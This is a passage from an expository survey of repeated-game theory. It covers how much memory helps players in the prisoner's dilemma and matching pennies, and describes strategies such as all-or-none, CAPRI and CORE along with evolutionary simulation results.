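This expression must also average zero, so the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times the opponent's. Against the cooperator in the first section, the player gained 30/11 and the opponent gained 10/11.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) proves that a longer memory gives a player no extra control over expected payoffs in games with a fixed probability δ of continuing. If any strategy can enforce a relation between expected payoffs, then so can one that mixes two fixed actions, or two fixed probability distributions over actions. Whatever the opponent does, one of the two pushes the result up to the target or above it, and the other pushes it down to the target or below.

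Suppose the player wants to fix the opponent's expected payoff per round at 2. Cooperating gives the opponent at least 3, and defecting gives at most 1, so C and D can serve as the two fixed actions. Dimou and McAvoy's formula shows that this target requires δ of at least 1/2, however complex the strategy. When δ is exactly 1/2, the player cooperates with probability 1/2 in the first round and then uses (1, 0, 1/2, 0). An opponent who always defects expects 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The first round has half the total weight, so the average is 2. If the opponent always cooperates, the player cooperates with probability 1/2 in the first round, 3/4 in the second, 7/8 in the third and so on, and the opponent's weighted average payoff is again 2.

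In Dimou and McAvoy's general construction, the player remembers the opponent's last action and their own action probabilities from the last round. These probabilities can depend on the entire history of play, so one round of memory can hold more information here than in an ordinary memory-one strategy. Because the update rule is linear, the player can instead draw one of the two distributions at random and remember only which one it was. The strategy is then a hidden Markov model with two states.

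If the relation is additive, an even simpler reactive strategy can guarantee it. Some relations are impossible to guarantee with any amount of memory. For example, no strategy can guarantee equal expected payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma that might stop after any round, although Tit for Tat guarantees equal average payoffs if the game is endless.

### Matching pennies

Extra memory can help a great deal in competitive games, but only if there is an enormous amount of it. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each show heads or tails. The guesser wins 1 from the hider if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both choose at random in every round, each averages 0.

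Now suppose that each player must use a deterministic machine of limited size, but can choose it at random before the game. The hider can toss 1,000 coins in advance and build a 1,000-state machine that repeats the results forever. After one pass through the sequence, the guesser could win every later round by remembering it. But a machine that can remember any such sequence needs a different state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

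A guesser with a million states does badly. The state its machine is in at the start of a pass amounts to a plan for guessing the next 1,000 tosses. Any one plan has a chance below 1 in 400 million of getting at least 600 right, so the chance that at least one of the million plans does so is below 1 in 400. If none does, the guesser wins fewer than 600 rounds in every pass and averages less than 0.2 per round.

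This idea underlies a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath, which Neyman proves in his survey. Suppose the hider has n states. If the guesser's number of states grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, the hider can keep the average loss close to zero as both machines grow. If it grows exponentially faster than 2ⁿ, for example as 2.1ⁿ, the guesser eventually wins almost every round.

The guesser can win without identifying the hider's machine. Suppose the hider has ten states. The guesser predicts a random sequence of ten moves and the point at which the hider's machine will start to repeat itself. With probability at least 1 in 10 × 2¹⁰, or 1 in 10,240, both predictions are right and the guesser wins every round from then on. If a prediction turns out wrong, the guesser tries a new pair. Each attempt takes ten states, so a machine with 307,200 states can make 30,720 attempts and has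 about a 95% chance of success. Ben-Porath's simpler guarantee, which covers every ten-state machine with certainty, would take about 10²⁴ states.

Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result in 1988 for players who recall a limited number of rounds. He showed that the hider is safe in the long run as long as the guesser's recall grows more slowly than any exponential function of the hider's. For example, a hider who recalls 40 rounds can usually follow a random cycle of 100,000 moves, because the last 40 moves almost always identify the place in the cycle. A guesser who recalls 1,000 rounds has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories to respond to, but this is far too few to win 60% of the rounds against most such cycles. A guesser who recalled slightly more than 100,000 rounds could look up which move came next on the previous pass through the cycle.

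These theorems are compatible with Press and Dyson's result. A guesser who knew the hider's sequence would need only 1,000 states to win every round. The extra states help it discover which sequence the hider has drawn. They would be useless if machines could toss coins during the game, because a hider with a single state could then average zero against anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round, even against a vastly larger machine.

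### Opponents the player doesn't know

Press and Dyson's result assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same. If the opponent might change it, a player could have reasons to use a longer record of past moves. The player does best to cooperate fully against an extortionate strategy that never changes. But it can be better to refuse to cooperate for a while if the opponent might give up extortion once it stops benefiting them. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair offer in a negotiation.

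The result also compares long-run average payoffs, which leave out payoffs lost while learning about the opponent and any advantage from planning for the last round. LaPorte and colleagues show that the result still holds with discounting, but the substitute strategy then has to match the opening rounds too, because they count for more.

The most important assumption in practice is that the player already knows the opponent's strategy. Against each opponent, some strategy with the same memory as the opponent's does as well as any other, but the best strategy may differ between opponents. Suppose the hider in matching pennies is equally likely to be someone who always shows heads or someone who always shows tails. Neither strategy uses any memory. A guesser without memory averages 0, but one who remembers a single round wins every round after the first. Zhu and Lin state that in a repeated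 game, facing such a mixture is equivalent to facing one opponent who randomizes in every round. Their proof considers only players who ignore the past, and this example shows that the claim fails for players who use it.

Sometimes no finite memory is enough. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is equally likely to play Tit for Tat or a Generous Tit for Tat that forgives half of all defections, and both open with cooperation. The best response to Tit for Tat is to keep cooperating, which earns an average of 3 per round. The best response to the generous version is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which earns 3.25. The player can test the opponent by defecting once and then cooperating. If the opponent cooperates immediately after the defection, it must be the generous one, but if it retaliates, it could be either.

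To average 3 against Tit for Tat, a player with finite memory must eventually stop testing for good. By then, a generous opponent may have retaliated every time by chance, which has probability 1/2ᵏ after k tests, and the player will average 3 instead of 3.25. A player with unlimited memory can keep testing forever at longer and longer intervals, such as in rounds 10, 100 and 1,000. These tests don't lower the player's long-run average, and a generous opponent eventually forgives one. This player averages the full 3.125 across the two opponents, which no player with finite memory can reach.

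Zhu and Lin prove more generally that the best response to a mixture of fixed-memory opponents need not have a fixed memory. It is also hard to compute, because the player doesn't know the opponent's type and has to weigh what each move earns against what it reveals about that type. No algorithm can solve every infinitely long decision problem with hidden information. Researchers suspect that problems like this one, where the hidden information never changes, are not much easier, but they have not proved it.

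A computer tournament poses the same problem because one strategy has to cope with many opponents. The strategies that Harper and colleagues trained for this setting won standard tournaments. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* that players with long memories also did well in evolving populations, where they outperformed many strategies that do well when only two players meet.

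## What can two or three rounds of memory do that one cannot?

A player who knows the opponent's strategy needs no more memory than the opponent has. Remembering more rounds can still help someone choosing a strategy for both players to use, especially if players sometimes make mistakes. The strategy has to restore cooperation after an execution error without letting an opponent profit from defecting on purpose, but an accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate one when it happens.

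### One mistake under two simple strategies

Suppose two players are cooperating when the first defects by mistake. The table shows what follows if neither errs again, with the first player's move first:

| Rounds since the error | Two Tit for Tat players | Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | DC | DC |
| 1 | CD | DD |
| 2 | DC | CC |
| 3 | CD | CC |
| 4 | DC | CC |

If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Only another error ends the alternation, and it is as likely to start mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If both players use Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the one who defected by mistake earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch to cooperation.

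Always Defect exploits that last step. A Win-Stay Lose-Shift player who meets it earns 0, changes to D, earns 1, and changes back to C. The defector alternately earns 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is the same as mutual cooperation. In the donation game the defector averages b/2, which is more than the b − c from mutual cooperation when b < 2c.

Generous Tit for Tat avoids both problems with one round of memory and some randomness. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 1% error rate, two such players cooperate 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% for two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players. It can also deter defectors whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, point to a different weakness. Players who always cooperate do as well as the others in a Generous Tit for Tat population, so they can become common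 by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Win-Stay Lose-Shift limits the spread of unconditional cooperators because its players, after defecting against one by mistake, earn 5 and keep defecting until the next error.

### Cooperating only after matching moves

Hilbe and colleagues look for strategies that keep the strengths of Win-Stay Lose-Shift but punish for longer. They set three requirements for a number of rounds k:

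- Players continue to cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Two players with the same strategy need at most k rounds to correct an error before they cooperate again.
- A player who cooperates while the opponent defects then defects for at least k rounds.

For each k, only one strategy meets all three, ignoring differences that matter only after rare errors. Hilbe and colleagues call it all-or-none. The player cooperates if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds, and defects otherwise. For k = 1 this is Win-Stay Lose-Shift. For k = 2, a mistaken defection is followed by two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again.

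To find out when the strategy is stable, suppose a player defects against an all-or-none opponent in the donation game. The player earns b in that round and at best 0 in each of the next k rounds, because the opponent is defecting. Cooperating during the punishment would cost c and start the count again. Over these k + 1 rounds, the defector earns b, whereas a cooperator would have earned (k + 1)(b − c). Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

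(k + 1)(b − c) ≥ b, or equivalently b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k

For a general prisoner's dilemma, the condition is k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), where the ratio is the one-off gain from defecting divided by the loss in each round of punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 1, which is why Always Defect earns only as much as cooperation does against Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

Longer punishment also makes errors more expensive. At an error rate of 1%, two players' moves match with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Both intend to cooperate only after k matches in a row, which has probability 0.9802ᵏ. The last column follows from this:

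| k | Smallest b/c | Rows in a full table | States in a machine | Cooperation at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 16 | 3 | 95.2% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 64 | 4 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1,024 | 6 | 89.7% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1,048,576 | 11 | 81.2% |

The second round of memory lowers the required benefit by half the cost of cooperation, the third by a sixth of that cost, and the tenth by about a ninetieth. Each extra round of memory also adds a round of mutual defection after every error, so there is no reason to use more memory than the game requires.

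The table of histories grows much faster than the number of states the strategy needs. A player only has to track the length of the current run of matching moves, up to k, so k + 1 states are enough.

Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies at an error rate of 1%. They looked for strategies that earn strictly more against themselves than any of the others earns against them. For benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found 11 that cooperate with themselves. Four are equivalent to all-or-none with k = 2, four are equivalent to Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and three are versions of Win-Stay Lose-Shift that punish with a delay. Errors raise the required ratios slightly, to about 1.53 for k = 2 and 2.04 for Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

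### How much a player can forgive

All-or-none players respond to both players' moves. Glynatsi and colleagues ask what reactive-n strategies, which use only the opponent's last n moves, can do. They look for partner strategies, which never defect first and are in Nash equilibrium with themselves. Without errors, two partners cooperate in every round.

Their method for testing a reactive-n strategy has three steps:

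1. Check that the player always cooperates after n cooperations by the opponent.
2. List the deterministic strategies that depend only on a player's own last n moves. Each of them ends up repeating a fixed sequence, such as CD or CCD.
3. Calculate the average payoff of each sequence against the strategy being tested, and check that none earns more than mutual cooperation.

The second step is enough because some best response always has this form, and most of the resulting conditions turn out to be redundant.

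In the donation game, one calculation gives all the conditions. Suppose an opponent repeats a sequence in which a share d of the moves are defections, and the player responds by cooperating with average probability p. The opponent earns bp − c(1 − d) per round. This is no more than b − c if

p ≤ 1 − d × c/b

For the sequence CD, the player alternately sees CD and DC as the opponent's last two moves, with the older move first. Half the opponent's moves are defections, so the two probabilities may average at most 1 − c/(2b). The full list for two and three rounds is:

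| Memory | Sequence | Histories to average over | Upper limit | Limit if b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CD | CD, DC | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| 2 | D | DD | 1 − c/b | 2/3 |
| 3 | CD | CDC, DCD | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| 3 | CCD | CCD, CDC, DCC | 1 − c/(3b) | 8/9 |
| 3 | CDD | CDD, DCD, DDC | 1 − 2c/(3b) | 7/9 |
| 3 | CCDD | CCD, CDD, DDC, DCC | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| 3 | D | DDD | 1 − c/b | 2/3 |

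These conditions explain the example from LaPorte and colleagues in the previous section. Their strategy cooperated with probability 0.85 after one defection in two rounds, slightly above the limit of 5/6, so an opponent could gain by alternating. Tit for Two Tats is never a partner, whatever the benefit and cost, because it always cooperates after both CD and DC. With general payoffs, there are more conditions.

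The conditions for n = 2 leave the player free to choose when to punish, as these three partners show for b = 3 and c = 1:

| How the player punishes | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once (Generous Tit for Tat) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| One round late | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| By counting | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

A counting strategy ignores the order of the opponent's moves, so the conditions for being a partner are simple for any memory length. If the opponent defected k times in the last n rounds, a partner must cooperate with probability at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b). With ten rounds of memory and the same b and c, each remembered defection lowers this limit by 1/30. A player who also remembers the order can be more forgiving after one sequence and stricter after another with the same count. For example, a reactive-3 partner can always cooperate after CDC if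 it cooperates after DCD with probability at most 2/3 and meets the other conditions.

The order also matters in practice, because players rarely cooperate without fail. Glynatsi and colleagues find that strategies close to a partner, such as one that cooperates after CC with probability 0.99, resist competitors better if they punish immediately.

In the three examples above, each defection by one player causes, on average, a third of a defection by the other. One mistake therefore causes an average of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or half a further defection, whereas it causes 2k further defections in an all-or-none pair. If errors are very rare, almost all partners remain close to an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Tit for Tat is an exception, because the alternation reduces its earnings against itself to about (b − c)/2, while a player who always cooperates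 with it earns about b − c.

At higher error rates, Glynatsi and colleagues can guarantee an exact equilibrium only for strategies that give every opponent the same payoff. With one round of memory, the only cooperative strategy of this kind is Generous Tit for Tat, and longer memory adds versions that punish later. It is not known whether other partner strategies remain exact equilibria at these error rates.

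Longer memory gives the player more ways to spread out the punishment. It doesn't make cooperation possible at lower benefits here, because one round of memory is enough whenever b exceeds c.

### Repairing errors without falling behind

A partner removes the incentive to defect, but it can still do much worse than a defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, Always Defect earns 2 per round against Generous Tit for Tat, which loses 2/3. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, look for deterministic strategies that also protect the player from this. They use three criteria:

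- **Efficiency:** two players with the strategy cooperate almost all the time if errors are rare enough.
- **Defensibility:** no opponent can earn more than the player in any repeating cycle of play without errors.
- **Distinguishability:** the player earns more than an opponent who always cooperates.

The first two are enough for an equilibrium when errors are very rare. The two players' average payoff can't exceed 3, and the opponent never earns more than the player, so the opponent can't earn more than 3. The argument works for any prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, so these strategies don't need the minimum benefit that all-or-none does.

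One round of memory is not enough for a player to be defensible, sustain cooperation and recover reliably from errors all at once. A defensible player must defect after CD, or Always Defect could exploit it in every round. It must also defect after DD, or Always Defect could exploit it in every other round. To sustain cooperation, it must cooperate after CC. That leaves Tit for Tat and Grim, which differ only after DC, and neither recovers reliably from errors.

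Yi and colleagues found that four memory-two strategies meet all three criteria. They chose TFT-ATFT, which also recovers if both players make a mistake in the same round. A player using it normally plays Tit for Tat, but after defecting by mistake switches to anti-Tit for Tat, doing the opposite of the opponent's last move. The player returns to Tit for Tat once cooperation resumes, or if the opponent defects twice in a row while the player cooperates.

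Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, extended the search to three rounds with a supercomputer. They call a strategy that meets the first two criteria a friendly rival:

| Rounds remembered | Deterministic strategies | Friendly rivals | Also distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹² | 4.3 × 10¹² |

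The test for defensibility uses a graph with an arrow from each history to the two histories that can follow it, one for each move the opponent might make. In every loop of arrows, the player must exploit the opponent at least as often as the opponent exploits the player. The test covers opponents with any amount of memory, because play follows the arrows whatever the opponent does.

From the trillions of candidates, Murase and Baek picked one that people can remember. They named it CAPRI after its five rules:

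1. **Cooperate** after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. **Punish** an opponent's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **Recover** by cooperating if either player cooperates after a period of mutual defection.
5. **In** all other cases, defect.

Only 14 of the 64 rows in CAPRI's table contain C. The table below follows both strategies after a mistake by the first player:

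| Rounds since the error | Two TFT-ATFT players | Two CAPRI players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | DC | DC |
| 1 | DD | CD |
| 2 | CD | CC |
| 3 | CC | CC |

In both cases, each player exploits the other once, so neither falls behind. CAPRI takes two rounds to recover, as does Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and no friendly rival can recover faster because the second player has to punish at least once.

TFT-ATFT needs two rounds of memory because players can recognize their own mistake only by comparing their last move with the opponent's move before it. CAPRI's faster repair needs a third round. A player who tried the same repair with only two rounds of memory would have to cooperate both after punishing the opponent and after accepting punishment. An opponent could exploit this by repeating D, D, C. The player would respond with C, C, D, because it would mistake the first defection in each cycle for fair punishment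 of its own earlier defection. The opponent would earn 10 points every three rounds and the player only 5. With a third round of memory, the player can see that its earlier defection was itself a punishment, so the opponent's new defection is not fair punishment.

TFT-ATFT is an equilibrium only in the limit of very rare errors. After a mistake, a player who keeps cooperating and accepts one defection returns to CC one round sooner than one who follows TFT-ATFT. In the donation game, this gains the player b − c per mistake. This is why TFT-ATFT is not among the 11 stable strategies that Hilbe and colleagues found at an error rate of 1%.

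When Murase and Baek paired CAPRI with random memory-three opponents, CAPRI usually earned more than its opponent, while TFT-ATFT mostly tied. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI to groups. Exact checks confirmed that the extension works for two and three players, but checking four players exactly required too much computation, so the evidence for that case comes from simulated games.

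### The same strategies as small machines

Murase and Baek reduced the 16 histories of TFT-ATFT to four states with the merging procedure from the third section. With descriptive names for the states, the machine is:

| State | Move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | C | Friendly | Retaliate |
| Retaliate | D | Friendly | Retaliate |
| Mistake | D | Mistake | Amends |
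| Amends | C | Friendly | Friendly |

The first two states are ordinary Tit for Tat. A player in the Friendly state who defects by mistake while the opponent cooperates moves to the Mistake state. If the opponent always cooperates, the player stays there and keeps defecting, which meets the third criterion.

The same procedure reduces CAPRI's 64 histories to seven states:

| State | Move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
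|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | C | Trust | Punish |
| Punish | D | Reconcile | Guard 1 |
| Reconcile | C | Trust | Guard 0 |
| Guard 0 | D | Guard 0 | Guard 1 |
| Guard 1 | D | Guard 0 | Guard 2 |
| Guard 2 | D | Reconcile | Guard 2 |
| Apologize | C | Guard 0 | Reconcile |

The number in each Guard state is how many of the most recent rounds in a row ended in mutual defection, up to two. A player in Trust who defects by mistake goes to Apologize and expects to be punished. If the opponent cooperates instead, they are probably an unconditional cooperator, so the player moves to Guard 0 and exploits them.

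This table shows why nobody can get ahead of CAPRI. Without errors, play never enters Apologize. Whenever an opponent exploits the player in Trust or Reconcile, the player starts defecting. The only ways back to cooperation are from Punish and Guard 2, and both require the opponent to cooperate while the player defects. So after each exploitation, the opponent must let the player exploit it in return before it can exploit the player again.

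Both machines leave out some of what happens after errors, and covering every error takes more states.

### Replacing the window with a counter

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, propose a strategy called CORE, which keeps a running score instead of a list of recent rounds. The score starts at 0 and can't exceed a threshold θ*. The player cooperates only when the score equals θ*. After each round, the score changes as follows:

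- If both players made the same move, it rises by 1, unless it is already at θ*.
- If their moves differed and the score was below θ*, it falls by 1, but not below 0.
- If their moves differed and the score was at θ*, it returns to 0.

CORE is an equilibrium if θ* ≥ c/(b − c), the same condition as for all-or-none with k = θ*. In both cases, an opponent who defects from mutual cooperation must go through θ* rounds of punishment before the player cooperates again. Both strategies also need θ* + 1 states, so CORE's advantage isn't that it needs fewer.

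The two strategies differ when moves don't match during the punishment. All-or-none restarts the count, while CORE loses only one point. With a threshold of one or two, the strategies are identical. At a threshold of ten and an error rate of 1%, two CORE players cooperate 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% for all-or-none. At an error rate of 5%, the figures are 46.7% and 38.2%.

CORE has a larger advantage when the players use different thresholds. Suppose one all-or-none player waits for three matching rounds and the other for five. After an error, both defect three times. The first then cooperates while the second is still defecting, so both start counting again and the pattern repeats. Two CORE players with the same thresholds find their way back:

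| Rounds since the error | First player's score (θ* = 3) | Second player's score (θ* = 5) | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | DD |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | DD |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | DD |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | CD |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | DD |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | DD |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | DD |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | CC |

The second player keeps most of the score after the failed attempt in round 4, so both players reach their thresholds in round 8. Zhang and colleagues found high rates of cooperation for many other pairs of thresholds.

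CORE has infinite memory depth when its threshold is three or more. If matching and differing moves alternate while the player is defecting, the score could be moving between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2, and it is impossible to tell which from those rounds alone, however many there are.

Unlike CAPRI, CORE doesn't protect the player from falling behind. Against Always Defect, CORE's score rises to the threshold during mutual defection, so the player cooperates once every θ* + 1 rounds and is exploited each time. A higher threshold makes this rarer, but recovering from each mistake then takes longer.

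## Does evolution favour longer memory?

A strategy that would resist every competitor if everyone used it may still never become common. Researchers simulate populations in which successful strategies spread to find out which ones become common.

### How the simulations work

Each member of the population has a strategy, plays the repeated game with others and earns an average payoff. Members then copy one another's strategies, and are more likely to copy someone with a higher payoff. Occasionally a member tries a random new strategy, called a mutant. The same mathematics can describe genetic inheritance or people learning by imitation.

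If mutants are rare, each one either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next appears. The population therefore nearly always has a single strategy, and the simulation only needs the probability that a mutant takes over. In the formula that Hilbe and colleagues and Glynatsi and colleagues use, this probability depends on the selection strength s, which determines how much payoffs matter. In the simplest case, the mutant earns d more than the others throughout, and in a population of N players the formula becomes

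probability of taking over = (1 − e^(−sd)) / (1 − e^(−Nsd))

With 100 players, this gives:

| Selection strength | Mutant earns 0.1 more | Mutant earns the same | Mutant earns 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05% | 1% | 0.95% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.0005% |

Strategies replace one another almost at random when selection is weak, but under strong selection a strategy that earns less than the current one almost never replaces it.

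Researchers have used such models to ask whether cooperation rises when everyone can remember more, and whether a longer memory spreads when players with different memories compete. The answers can differ, because a population may do best with long memories even though each player would gain from a shorter one.

### When everyone can remember more

Baek and colleagues compare reactive-1 strategies with memory-one strategies in populations of 100 with an error rate of 1%. There are only four deterministic reactive-1 strategies: Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and its opposite. Populations tend to cycle through the first three. Tit for Tat can replace Always Defect, but errors then cause long runs of retaliation between Tit for Tat players, so Always Cooperate replaces Tit for Tat. Always Defect soon replaces Always Cooperate.

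Defection lasts longest in this cycle. In one example, the population spends 61.9% of its time at Always Defect. A single Tit for Tat player among those defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over, barely more than the 1% chance for a mutant with no advantage.

A player who also remembers their own last move can use Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which breaks the cycle if the cost of cooperation is low enough. In a low-cost example, the population uses Win-Stay Lose-Shift 26.0% of the time and Always Defect 10.9% of the time. In a high-cost example, the figures are 7.8% and 26.6%. With stronger selection and low costs, Win-Stay Lose-Shift reaches almost 100%.

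Baek and colleagues also allowed strategies to use any probability of cooperating. Under weak selection, the most favoured reactive strategy is a generous one only if the cost of cooperation is below about a quarter of the benefit. The most favoured memory-one strategy is a variant of Win-Stay Lose-Shift for costs up to about 45% of the benefit.

Hilbe and colleagues tested the effect of remembering a second round. They started populations of 100 with unconditional defectors and introduced ten million mutants, drawing each probability of cooperating uniformly between 0 and 1. Cooperation rose sharply among memory-two players once the benefit exceeded 1.5 times the cost, but more gradually among memory-one players, where it became substantial only above twice the cost. The all-or-none strategies from the previous section become stable at the same thresholds, 1.5 times the cost with two rounds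 of memory and twice the cost with one.

The strategies that evolved also resembled all-or-none. Memory-two players could have used Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but their most common strategies used both remembered rounds. Hilbe and colleagues note that Kristian Lindgren, and separately Christoph Hauert and Heinz Georg Schuster, had already seen similar strategies in simulations with two rounds of memory.

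Selection shapes a longer table less precisely. A memory-two player meets each of the 16 histories less often than a memory-one player meets each of the four outcomes, so a poor response to any one of them lowers the player's payoff less. The memory-two strategies that evolved therefore matched all-or-none less closely than the memory-one strategies did.

Glynatsi and colleagues ran similar simulations for reactive strategies with one, two and three rounds of memory. Cooperation increased with memory, but was high only when partner strategies, which never defect first and leave the opponent no reason to defect, were common. As memory gets longer, the set of partners grows relative to the set of strategies that sustain mutual defection, so a random mutant is more likely to be close to a partner.

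Most of this benefit depends on remembering when players cooperated. Glynatsi and colleagues found a much smaller effect when players remembered only how often their opponents had cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues found no substantial gain from up to three rounds of such memory. They argue that players who remember the timing can coordinate better because they know whether both made the same move in the same round.

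### Measuring the effect of a whole set of strategies

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, study populations in which people play only with their neighbours in a network. They ask how large the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half the time under weak selection. The answer depends on two numbers:

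threshold for b/c = (Lτ + 1) / (τ + L)

The number τ describes the network and equals the threshold if each pair plays only once. The indicator L describes everything else: the set of strategies, the error rate and the chance of another round. When L is above 1, repetition helps cooperation, and it helps more the closer L is to 1. Repetition makes no difference if L is infinite and makes cooperation harder if L is negative.

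In an endless game without errors, L is 5 for deterministic reactive-1 strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for deterministic memory-one strategies. The formula then gives these thresholds:

| Population | One round only | Reactive-1 | Memory-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with τ = 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 players who all meet equally often (τ = −99) | Never | 5.3 | 2.3 |

In a very large population where everyone meets equally often, the threshold approaches L itself.

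The value of 5 is possible to check by hand for such a population. Counting opening moves, there are eight deterministic reactive-1 strategies. Under weak selection, all eight stay about equally common. A strategy gains slightly if it earns more with its own copies than other strategies earn with theirs, or if it earns more than its opponents in mixed pairs. Multiplying each strategy's gain by how often it cooperates with itself, and adding up the results, shows that selection favours cooperation if

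1.5 × (b − c) > b + c

The inequality simplifies to b/c > 5. On the left side of the original inequality, the two versions of Always Cooperate contribute 1, and the Tit for Tat player who opens with cooperation contributes 0.5. The right side is what unconditional cooperators lose to other strategies.

If errors occur, however rarely, Tit for Tat players cooperate with each other only half the time in the long run, whichever move they open with. The 1.5 then falls to 1, and no benefit is large enough because b − c can never exceed b + c. This is why Sun and colleagues find that L jumps from 5 to infinity as soon as errors occur. It also fits Baek and colleagues' finding that, under weak selection, Always Defect is the most common of the four deterministic reactive-1 rules at every cost.

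For deterministic memory-one strategies, L is positive at low error rates and negative at higher ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that reactive strategies cope better with frequent errors. In the deterministic case, this means only that repetition makes no difference to reactive players, while it makes cooperation harder for memory-one players. Reactive strategies that use probabilities also do better than their memory-one counterparts when errors are frequent, and L stays finite in that case.

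In endless games without errors, L falls as players remember more rounds. But if the chance of another round is 50%, a game lasts only two rounds on average, so a player who can remember three rounds rarely has three to remember. Sun and colleagues find that shorter memories support cooperation better when another round is unlikely, and longer memories when it is likely.

The threshold is only the point where cooperation passes 50%, and under weak selection cooperation may barely exceed that level. Sun and colleagues' result and Press and Dyson's proof can both be true, although Sun and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view, based on Press and Dyson, that longer memory has no advantage. The proof is about one player facing a fixed opponent, whereas in Sun and colleagues' model everyone's options change at once.

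### One round can be enough in a large population

Nowak simulated populations of 1,000 in which each player had a 1% chance of trying a random strategy, so about ten new strategies appeared each generation. In a new strategy, each probability of cooperating had a one in three chance of being almost 0 and a one in three chance of being almost 1. With these settings, memory-one players reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma in the simulation. In donation games with populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation stayed high even when its cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

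This leaves a second round of memory almost nothing to improve in the prisoner's dilemma. Populations usually lose cooperation because their players gradually become too forgiving, which lets defectors in. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies. It also shortens periods of defection, because strategies similar to Tit for Tat appear sooner. But in a population of 100, more mutation shortens periods of cooperation.

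Remembering a second round still helped in two cases. When Nowak allowed only probabilities very close to 0 or 1, memory-one players fell short of the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma, but memory-two players reached it. A second round also helped in the snowdrift game, where a player does best in each round by doing the opposite of what the opponent does. Taking turns often gives the highest payoff in this game. Memory-two populations learned to do this, but memory-one populations tended to get stuck with strategies in which one player exploits the other for long periods.

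### When different memories compete

All these simulations give every player the same memory. Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, instead compare strategies by the probability that each is a best response to an arbitrary opponent. They argue that the best strategy with a longer memory always has a higher probability than the best one with a shorter memory.

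The argument relies on opponents who set traps. Suppose a player who remembers L rounds always defects after a certain history. An opponent who remembers one more round can cooperate until the player defects after that history, and then defect forever. The player would have earned more by cooperating once, so the original strategy is not a best response to this opponent. Such a trap exists for any limited memory.

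This is weak evidence that longer memory would spread. The measure counts only exact best responses, so a strategy that falls slightly short counts the same as one that does terribly. The result also depends on how often players meet opponents with long memories. Li and Kendall say their theorems may not hold when players make errors.

They also designed a strategy called MEM2, which won a tournament of 19 strategies with 3.05 points per round, compared with 2.80 for Grim and 2.67 for Tit for Tat. They then ran populations of five to ten strategies from the same list for 100 generations without mutation, repeating each setting 50,000 times. MEM2 was the most common strategy on average at the end.

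However, MEM2's success doesn't show how useful two rounds of memory are, because its memory depth is greater than two. After every second round, the player reviews the last two and chooses between Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats and Always Defect for the next two. Suppose the opponent defects once after a long period of mutual cooperation. If this happens in the first round of a pair, the player retaliates once and then cooperates again. If it happens in the second, the player defects in both of the next two rounds. The player's next move therefore can't always be worked out from recent moves alone, so MEM2 has infinite memory depth, like the odd-even machine in the third section.

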